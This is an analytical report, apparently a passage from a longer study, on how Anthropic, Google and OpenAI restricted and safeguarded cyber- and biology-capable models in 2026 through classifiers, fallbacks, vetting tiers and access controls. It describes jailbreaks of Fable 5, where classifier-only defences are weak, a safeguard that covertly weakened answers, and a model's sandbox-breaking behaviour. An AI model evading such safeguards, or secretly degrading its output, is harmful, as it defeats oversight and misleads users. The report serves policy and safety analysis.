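Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. For each flaw found in open-source software, Anthropic or an outside firm first reproduced the problem, reassessed its severity, checked whether a fix already existed, and wrote a report. The maintainer then had to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

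Anthropic gave three reasons why only 75 of the 530 serious flaws were known to be patched by 22 May. Some maintainers had patched flaws without announcing it, many were overloaded, and it was still early. By convention, a finder waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days.

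Enough time has passed to test this last reason. According to Anthropic figures reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 1,596 flaws of every severity had been disclosed by 22 May and 97 had been patched. The last of their 90-day periods ended in August. Around that time, Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, a difference he could not explain. Even 421 is only about a quarter of the number disclosed by May, and it includes fixes for flaws disclosed later. Overload therefore looks like a better explanation than the 90-day period, unless maintainers patched many flaws quietly.

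Even more findings were still waiting to be disclosed. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then and had reported fewer than 10% to maintainers. In 18 cases, someone had already patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. If others can find these flaws independently, attackers could too, so the delay carries a risk.

Organisations that owned the code moved much faster. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws itself. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. A restricted model therefore helps most when the partner can fix the flaws the model finds. Giving more organisations access does little for volunteers who already have more reports than they can read.

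A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, which often takes a long time, and its publication can show attackers where the old version was weak. Anthropic warned that models like Mythos Preview make this delay more dangerous by cutting the time and cost of writing an exploit. It advised software makers to issue fixes faster and network defenders to test and install them faster. Anthropic's counts don't measure how many attacks the project prevented. In the one case it described, the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. That case involved a hijacked email account and fake phone calls, not a repaired software flaw.

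### Google's thirteen-day restriction

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon in the same way, but for a much shorter time. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to its own teams and members of its Fairwind Program. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) describes these members as governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders the program prioritises. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams, and forbids them to resell or share it.

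Tulsee Doshi, who leads product for the Gemini models, told CNBC that Google started this way because it "gives us more confidence" and puts a model strong in cyber defence in defenders' hands early, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google was still working on safeguards against misuse in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and on ways to monitor the model and stop it when necessary. It set no date for wider access, but Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that access would grow once Google was convinced the model was robust enough.

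The general release came thirteen days later, on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced paid access for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that users of the free Gemini app still could not use it. Google also said it would add hundreds of partners to Fairwind. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that these partners, who are vetted defenders, get a version without the cyber guardrails, so the programme continued after the general release with a different purpose.

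The restriction lasted thirteen days, less than the two weeks that maintainers needed on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Partners may have found flaws in that time, but they can't have fixed many and got users to install the fixes. The first reason Doshi gave, confidence in the model, therefore explains the short restriction better than the second. Google may also have had a commercial reason to announce Argon before it could sell the model. It had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June, and rivals were releasing new models the same week.

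### Marketing, scarce capacity or caution

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell also advertises the model's power. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, pressed this point in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* after Anthropic released a public version in June. He recalled that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April warnings, and complained that the company had then "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who could pay. An article from DeepLearning.AI compared the launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. It said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", and argued that a company whose model is ahead of its competitors' has little to lose by waiting.

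In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic would not release details.

Anthropic said it limited the release because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. It argued that without these safeguards, almost anyone could soon attack flawed software cheaply. In response to the complaint about missing details, it cited the disclosure convention and promised to publish more once users had the patches. The convention is a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but it doesn't explain why the company's own totals for repaired flaws disagree.

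Anthropic partly conceded Schneier's point about other models. It wrote that many models on general sale could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse at exploiting what they found. The case for restriction rests mainly on the difference in exploitation, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often work from the flaw alone. Mozilla's tenfold increase and independent tests of the model's attacking ability suggest that the danger was real. The warning could still have been marketing, since accurate warnings can also attract customers.

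The timing of the public release is the best evidence for the sceptics. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards needed for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic can hardly have built the safeguards in a week, so either they were nearly ready on 2 June or it accepted a lower standard. The second explanation is at least partly right, because Anthropic had said on 2 June that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, but it released Fable 5 with broad ones to save time. But it had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class to the public once it had suitable safeguards, so the release itself was not a change of plan.

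The other suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone and presented the shortage as caution. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a report from the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes this speculation to White House advisers including the investor David Sacks. Some officials also feared that with 120 organisations using the model, Anthropic might not have enough capacity left for the government. Anthropic was short of capacity, and had recently signed deals for more with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, all Glasswing partners, but the new facilities would take time to open.

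A capacity shortage is a weaker explanation for Glasswing than for small releases in general. A company short of capacity would normally raise prices or limit usage, and Anthropic did limit subscribers' use of Fable 5 in June. With Glasswing, however, it gave away up to $100 million of usage and picked organisations by the importance of their code. It also tried to more than double the number of partners within a month of launch, which it is unlikely to have done if it lacked the capacity to serve them.

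The later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so a request to either should use about the same amount of computing. Scarce capacity therefore cannot explain why the public can use only one of them. A shortage may still have helped to keep the release of Mythos Preview small in April. Anthropic had no public version to compare it with then, and only the company's own figures on capacity and demand at the time could show how much a shortage contributed.

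## Offering one model in two versions with different safeguards

Choosing partners one organisation at a time leaves out nearly everyone who could use the model. Since June 2026, Anthropic's alternative has been to offer a public version, Claude Fable, and a restricted version, Claude Mythos. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so any difference in how they respond comes from the systems Anthropic runs around the model, mainly its safety classifiers.

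### How a request passes through Fable

When a user sends Fable a request, classifiers check the request while the model processes it, and they also check the reply. For cybersecurity, the check has two stages, according to SC Media's account of the system card. A probe screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) for signs of misuse. A second classifier then reviews only the traffic the probe flagged and makes the final decision. Anthropic presumably uses two stages because the probe takes little enough computation to run on everything.

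If the classifiers find nothing, Fable answers, and Anthropic says it then performs effectively the same as Mythos. If they detect a request about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an Opus model answers instead. In June, Opus 4.8 answered all of these requests. With Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, but blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

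Anthropic's June system card described the fallback as the most recent Opus model. By November that was Opus 5.5, which would have been a poor choice for cybersecurity because, with its safeguards off, it rediscovered 81.3% of the known flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, nearly as many as Mythos 5.2 (89.6%). A fallback model has to be good enough to be useful but too weak to give an attacker the help the classifier blocked. That is probably why Anthropic now uses a different fallback model for each field, although it has not explained the choice.

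In Anthropic's own apps the switch is automatic, and a notice shows the user which model answered. In the Messages API, Anthropic's main interface for other people's software, the switch is automatic only if the developer asks for it. Otherwise, the servers return an empty answer with a field that marks it as a refusal, a category such as "cyber", and a short explanation. Anthropic's documentation shows that this reply carries HTTP status 200, the code for success. A program that checks only for error codes would treat a block as a normal but empty reply.

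The developer can then send the request to another model or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company does not charge for a request that Fable refuses before writing anything. Switching models in a long conversation would normally cost extra because the new model has to process all the earlier text, so Anthropic offers a credit for this.

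The fallback does not guarantee an answer. According to UK AISI's documentation for its model-testing software, only a classifier's block triggers the switch, so if Fable refuses because of its training, the request does not go to another model. Opus models can also decline, and if every model on the developer's list does, the user gets a refusal.

### What changes in Mythos

Approval for Mythos removes only some safeguards. At launch, the Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones, so a biologist approved for drug research would still be unable to use the model to write exploits. Anthropic decides through its verification programmes which organisations qualify and how they prove it.

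Anthropic has described the difference between the two versions inconsistently. Its developer documentation stated that Mythos 5 "does not include these classifiers", which suggests that none remain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos as the same model as Fable with "more permissive safeguards". The later wording fits the programmes better, since they relax the safeguards one field at a time.

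Mythos also keeps its trained refusals. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. However, it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Anthropic also monitors Mythos use for patterns of misuse that show up only across several requests.

Anthropic cannot train Fable to be more cautious than Mythos, because the two share weights. Mythos can develop an exploit for an approved security team, so its training does not make it refuse all such work, and Fable's training is identical. If an attacker got an exploit request past Fable's classifiers, the underlying model would often comply, with the same skill as Mythos. Instructions that Anthropic adds to the prompt could make Fable somewhat more cautious, but most of the protection in cybersecurity has to come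 from the classifiers.

Any customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can also use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model for anything else. This narrow interface replaces much of the vetting used elsewhere.

### The written rules and the safety margin

After Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July 2026, Anthropic published its cyber rules, which sort requests into four categories to define what a classifier should block.

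| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
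| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic acknowledged that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, but it blocks them because it thinks they help attackers far more. The high-risk category is the main reason for having two versions, because a classifier with access only to the conversation cannot reliably determine who is asking or whether the system's owner has agreed.

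The rule on finding flaws is unusual because it depends on what other companies' models can do. If many models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable hurts defenders and barely slows attackers. If only Fable can find it, Anthropic wants to keep it from the public. This policy makes sense but is hard to apply because the classifier has to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. By September Anthropic had loosened the rule. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws but still blocks exploit development.

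Classifiers also make mistakes near the boundary, so Anthropic sets them to block even requests that are probably harmless unless they look very clearly safe. It calls this buffer the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

An example with invented numbers shows how many harmless requests the margin can block. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests in some field are harmful. A strict classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or 4,995. About 98% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless. Suppose the developer then moves the boundary so that the classifier blocks only 1% of harmless requests, or 999, and catches 95 of the harmful ones. Nearly 4,000 more harmless requests get through, along with four more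 harmful ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what those four requests could lead to. Most people would accept it if the worst result were a defaced website, but they might not if it were a new pathogen. A user whose harmless request goes to Opus still gets an answer, though a weaker one, so Anthropic can set a wider safety margin than a developer whose classifiers block such requests outright.

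The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work on only one narrow kind of request and may unlock only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic put in this group a June case in which Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

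Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The change therefore inconvenienced ordinary programmers to block a technique that, by Anthropic's account, had exposed nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the change while the US government was restricting access to the model, which may explain why it accepted a tradeoff that looks poor on technical grounds alone.

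To make such decisions more consistent, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

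Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff also spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch and, like participants in the public bounty, found no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak at the top level of its scale. However, testers work for a limited time, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

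### The August rewrite of the biology rules

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company narrowed the broad biology block it had placed on the model at launch. The company estimated that refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

Anthropic began with what it calls the classifier's constitution, the rules for telling permitted content from blocked content. Over several weeks, staff rewrote it to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research.

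Writing such rules is difficult because good and dangerous biology often involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom toxins that make blood pressure crash. A rule against growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have stopped both projects. If the rule made an exception for medicine, attackers could describe their work as medicine to get around it.

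Anthropic avoided most of this problem by letting Fable answer other kinds of request. Under the new rules, Fable can interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology, and help healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it wants to serve those users through trusted access.

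In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks, the requests that Fable passes on instead of answering, by about 85%. If people asked the same questions before and after the update, then Anthropic later judged that most of the requests the first classifier blocked were safe to answer.

Anthropic published much less about the harmful requests that get through. It said that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how often it fails to. Loosening a classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests usually lets more harmful ones through. Better rules and training can reduce both kinds of error, because a classifier that recognises a routine blood test no longer needs to block it as a precaution. Anthropic claims this kind of improvement, which is plausible for questions as far from weapons research as lab results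 and school biology, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without knowing how many harmful requests the classifier misses.

Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. This figure probably refers to the August improvement and not a further cut, since Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that the biology safeguards were the same as Fable 5's. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1.

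### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also puts classifiers around its models, but it relies more on training the models to refuse harmful requests. A harmful request to one of its general models has to get past both these refusals and the system-level classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activations. OpenAI also analyses past use to find and disrupt attackers whom these defences missed.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a separate set of safeguards for accounts it considers risky. The model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts, and monitoring covers more of their past activity. Most tiered access loosens safeguards for people who have verified their identity, but this measure tightens them for people whose behaviour looks suspicious.

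OpenAI loosens its safeguards in two steps. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level classifiers but leaves the model unchanged. Because of its training, the model still refuses some requests, including those for tests on live systems, so Daybreak Red offers separately trained variants that are more permissive.

In a post of 10 August 2026, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI measured the effect of each step using its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. This is the share of requests that a model carries out from an internal set that includes building exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges on a computer.

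| Model and access | Safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Standard refusals and system-level classifiers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Standard refusals, classifiers removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Earlier variant with fewer trained refusals | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Newer variant with still fewer trained refusals | 95.0% |

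Removing the classifiers raised the rate by only half a percentage point, because Sol itself refused nearly everything they would have caught. Almost all of the increase came from changing the model's training. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked for a tool to get around the password protection on a Mac and read the browser's stored cookies. Sol refused with or without the classifiers, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. Criminals use tools like this to take over accounts, which helps explain why OpenAI limits GPT-5.6-Cyber to a small group.

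The classifiers made only a half-point difference because OpenAI tested them on a model that was already refusing, which left them little to block. They would matter much more if a jailbreak overcame the trained refusals. The 2.0% is also a poor measure of Daybreak Blue's usefulness, because the test consists of advanced requests. Blue is for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches, which Sol generally does but the classifiers sometimes block.

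The completion rate also measures only whether a model is willing to attempt requests that OpenAI chose, not how well it carries them out. On another internal test, in which models search for flaws and write reports on them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Daybreak Blue also did best in the standard version of ExploitBench, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed the models more steps. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits in ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity.

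Sol's ExploitBench result is surprising given its 2.0% completion rate, because the benchmark consists of writing exploits. The most likely explanation is that Sol treats an exercise on a contained test system differently from a bare request for an attack tool. If so, its refusals depend on how someone presents a task as well as on the task itself. That helps researchers who describe their work honestly, but someone else could give the same description falsely.

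OpenAI has to train and test a second model, and the new training can make it worse at other tasks, as happened with the reports. Anthropic can relax the safeguards in one field for one customer by changing the classifiers, and the customer gets the full skill of the original model. But the public version has little trained resistance to the dual-use work that Mythos does, so a jailbreak that defeats only the classifiers is more dangerous in Anthropic's design, other things being equal. Neither company has published a test that measures this difference.

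### Safeguards that users could not see

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever a request went to Opus. The system card, published the same day, included a fourth area, the development of frontier language models (those at the leading edge of the field). Press reports the next day described the safeguard for this fourth area, which deliberately worked without telling users. Both accounts were accurate because they concerned different safeguards.

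This safeguard applied to requests for help with work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models. According to the original text, these measures "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*). Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activations to change its behaviour (thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

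Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that hid its action from the user, and a day later it announced a change to a visible fallback to Opus. It revised the system card on 11 June, and the main text no longer describes the original design. The list of changes at the front records the replacement, but someone who read only the main text could mistakenly conclude that the press had been wrong.

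Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It explained hiding the safeguard in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives, so the company could release the model sooner. Anthropic apologised and called this the wrong trade-off.

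A notice helps an attacker learn where the boundary lies, but this is equally true in cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic showed the notice even though the possible harm was greater. Secrecy also makes each false positive worse. A programmer who sees that Opus has answered can rephrase the question or use another company's model. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for the mistake in his own work, or publish a comparison that underrates the model. Even people whom the safeguard never affected had reason to wonder whether it had caused each poor answer they got.

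Making the safeguard visible did not satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in Fortune (2026) that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The restriction held back Anthropic's competitors but not Anthropic, and Howard's proposal addresses that conflict of interest. It would not reduce the risk that other developers would build similar models with weaker safeguards.

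By November Anthropic had also moved part of this restriction into training. It limited Fable 5.2's gains in certain AI research skills, such as making code run faster on AI chips, to keep those skills roughly level with Opus 5.5's. Anthropic announced the limit, but users see no notice when they ask for such work because nothing blocks the request. Mythos 5.2 has the same limit because it has the same weights, and Anthropic cannot remove the limit for an approved customer as it can remove a classifier.

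Other measures are hidden from users but do not weaken any answer. For example, TechSpot reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put invisible watermarks in the text and files they produce. OpenAI's stricter boundary for risky accounts is closer to the abandoned safeguard. OpenAI announced the boundary, and users subject to it can see the refusals. But the announcement did not mention telling account holders whether their account is considered risky, so a security researcher in this group might never learn that other customers would have received an answer.

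## Vetting users and enforcing the terms of access

A developer that gives some users looser safeguards has to find out who they are and keep everyone else out of their accounts. OpenAI started vetting security professionals under the name Trusted Access for Cyber, and since August 2026 its Daybreak programme has offered two levels of access, Blue and Red. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Both companies changed their rules during the autumn, so unless another date is given, this section describes OpenAI's rules as of 30 November 2026 and Anthropic's as of 2 December.

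### An application to Daybreak

A firm that tests banks' defences can apply for wider access if OpenAI's models keep refusing its requests. Any employee can start an application inside OpenAI's products, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the firm's security skills, its planned defensive work and the account it will use, and may ask for proof of identity. The company then weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Under the last criterion, an honest firm could lose out to one whose work protects more people, and signing a large contract does not guarantee approval.

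The firm also has to choose a level. Blue is for defensive work and Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research, so the bank testers need Red. Only organisations can apply for Red, but individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue.

After a firm is approved, the looser safeguards don't take effect until an account owner turns them on for particular staff or a particular API project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user then has to flip a switch before sending a request, and software that calls the model through the API can name the access level in the request. If the firm misses a step, its staff get the same refusals as the public. They will still get some refusals when everything is set up correctly, even with Red.

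Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI approves organisations for GPT-6 Cyber separately, after verifying their security setup. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from a project other than the account's default one and from an approved internet address. The extra caution fits OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings, which are Critical for GPT-6 Cyber and High for GPT-5.6-Cyber (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws*, 2026).

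### The narrowing of Daybreak Blue

The table gives OpenAI's access rules as of 30 November 2026. "Looser" means the model refuses fewer security requests than it does for the public.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Looser | Looser |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Looser |
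| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Looser |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Looser, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Looser |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Looser, with separate approval |

OpenAI's Blue access level has fallen behind the company's newest models. In August it loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommended it as the starting point for most defenders. By the end of November, the newest Sol model that a Blue-only customer could use with looser safeguards was two versions old. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said that vetted defenders would later get its advanced security abilities through Blue. Twelve weeks later, a firm with only Blue still had the same safeguards on Astra as the public. Even a firm with both levels had to use Red for GPT-6.2 Astra.

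OpenAI's help page gives no reason for this. The most likely reason is that OpenAI rated Astra Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol only High, and did not think Blue's checks were strict enough for the stronger model. The September plan may also be delayed rather than abandoned. In either case, independent researchers normally cannot get looser safeguards on any model newer than GPT-6 Sol, because individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI says it has made some exceptions.

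ETV Bharat reported that in RemoteExploitBench, an OpenAI test, Astra with Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. Like the completion rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, this result is a poor measure of Blue's value for ordinary defence. The loss of looser safeguards for malware analysis or incident response on the newest models matters more.

When the two levels launched, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio welcomed Blue for closing a gap in incident response. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, he pointed out that Hugging Face's staff couldn't use frontier models while responding to the July attack. The gap has partly reopened for the newest models. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who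 use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

### What each control protects against

Vetting happens at the start, while most other controls apply to every later login or request. The identity check stops an attacker from signing up under an invented name. It also makes bans more effective, because a person who has lost access cannot simply open another account.

An attacker who can't pass the check may try to take over the account of someone who has. The usual method is phishing, in which a fake login page collects the victim's password and any code sent to their phone. A hardware security key is a small device that responds only to the genuine site's address, so a fake page can't collect a usable response from it. In May, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive models would need phishing-resistant logins from 1 June, while organisations could attest that their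 own login systems offered equivalent protection. It then required hardware keys for all individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September. A key does not help if malware takes control of a computer after its owner has logged in.

Software usually logs in by sending an API key, a secret string of characters that anyone who copies it can use. The list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber reduces this risk because a stolen key won't work from the thief's own computer, though an intruder already inside the firm's network could still use it. Anthropic makes keys for the lowest level of its cyber programme expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will not accept them at all. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, which lets software prove its identity to the developer without a long-lived secret.

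The project switches limit how many people and programs can reach the looser model. They matter most for a company that also runs a public service on its OpenAI account. If the company turned on Red for the whole account, a stranger using its customer chatbot might reach a model that writes exploits.

The bans on resale and customer-facing use serve the same purpose. One approved firm that resold its access could undo the vetting of thousands of others. The bank testers may attack a client's systems with the client's explicit permission, but they may not let the client use the model. Companies that want to build Daybreak into products must use a separate partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies allowed to do so.

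The one case these controls don't cover is an approved user doing something forbidden from an approved computer. Only monitoring can catch this, perhaps after the harm has begun. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added more frequent check-ins between the model and the company during high-risk requests, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI also strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use a Codex setting that reviews actions needing extra permissions before they run, which guards against the model as well as the user.

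### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic used to offer vetted security professionals a single level of looser safeguards, only on its Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 it introduced three levels and added Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, every level now covers Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The levels differ in what users may do with these models, whereas OpenAI's differ in which models have looser safeguards.

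| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
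| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

The difference matters most to individuals. A bug bounty hunter (someone who finds flaws for rewards) can apply for Defense Access with a paid personal plan and use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest cyber model, for defensive work. OpenAI normally offers the same person looser safeguards only on older models.

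The bank testers would apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic tells applicants exactly what to prepare, while OpenAI describes its criteria only in general terms. A testing firm can qualify if it has recently been publicly credited with finding a flaw, holds a recognised testing accreditation, is a full member of an international forum for incident-response teams, or is authorised to assign official numbers to flaws. A small firm that meets none of these criteria must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last twelve months. It must also attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its staff's devices, restricts outbound network traffic and runs background checks.

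By default, approval covers only work on the firm's own systems and independent research, such as reporting flaws to software makers. To work for clients such as its banks, the firm would need to submit a second application for each service, with a target turnaround of about a week. The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may receive only the finished report. Anthropic is stricter here than OpenAI, whose ordinary Daybreak terms let approved staff test outside systems with permission.

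At every level of access, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic warns that its models may still refuse some permitted work while it refines the safeguards.

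Specialized Access is for the few teams whose authorised work is still blocked under Red Team Access. Operating a power grid does not by itself qualify a team, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access without needing reapproval for current models.

An honest, well-run firm can meet the professional requirements and still be refused access because of its clients or the laws it has to obey. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists as factors the legal environment an organisation works in and the risks that somebody could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, since these customers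 might repurpose what the firm produces.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic has said much less about vetting biologists. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September launch post, described a programme that would let life scientists use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stayed in place. The post also says Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By 25 November researchers could apply, and the programme covered Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's product page.

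Neither the launch post nor the product page explains what a biologist has to show, how long a review takes, or which kinds of research remain blocked. Requirements for applicants are easier to write in cybersecurity, which has public credits for finding flaws and recognised certificates for testers. A biologist could show a university post, publications or a laboratory's safety approval, but none of these would reveal whether a particular experiment was dangerous. Vague criteria may be harder to game, but they also leave a small laboratory unable to judge whether applying is worth the effort.

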